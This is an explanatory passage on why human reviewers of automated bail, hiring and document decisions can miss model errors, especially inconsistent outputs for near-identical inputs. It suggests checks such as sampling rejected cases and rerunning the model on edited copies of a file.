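How closely judges follow software is uncertain. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cites a large randomised trial in which giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical risk tool, had little effect on how many defendants they detained. The judges may have ignored the scores, or the scores may have matched what they already intended to do. The result suggests that a faulty score doesn't necessarily lead to a faulty decision, but it is not evidence that judges would notice the fault. A language model can also supply written reasons, which might persuade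 a judge more than a number does or give the judge something to check.

If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked resumes out of 500, they won't see a stronger candidate whom the model ranked 60th. To catch such errors, the recruiter would also have to read a random sample of the rejected resumes, because reading the shortlist more carefully wouldn't reveal who was missed.

Checking the quality of each output can miss reversals too. In Komarla and Szymanski's method, people and a second language model score each output on several criteria, and the team can set a minimum for each criterion so that a good average doesn't hide a serious weakness. But both outputs in a reversal could score well, because the fault is in how they compare with each other. A team would need to add a criterion that compares outputs for pairs of files.

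The reviewer could get the missing comparison from software that runs the model on edited copies of the file. A judge who saw "refuse" for two convictions and "approve" for three would know not to rely on either answer.
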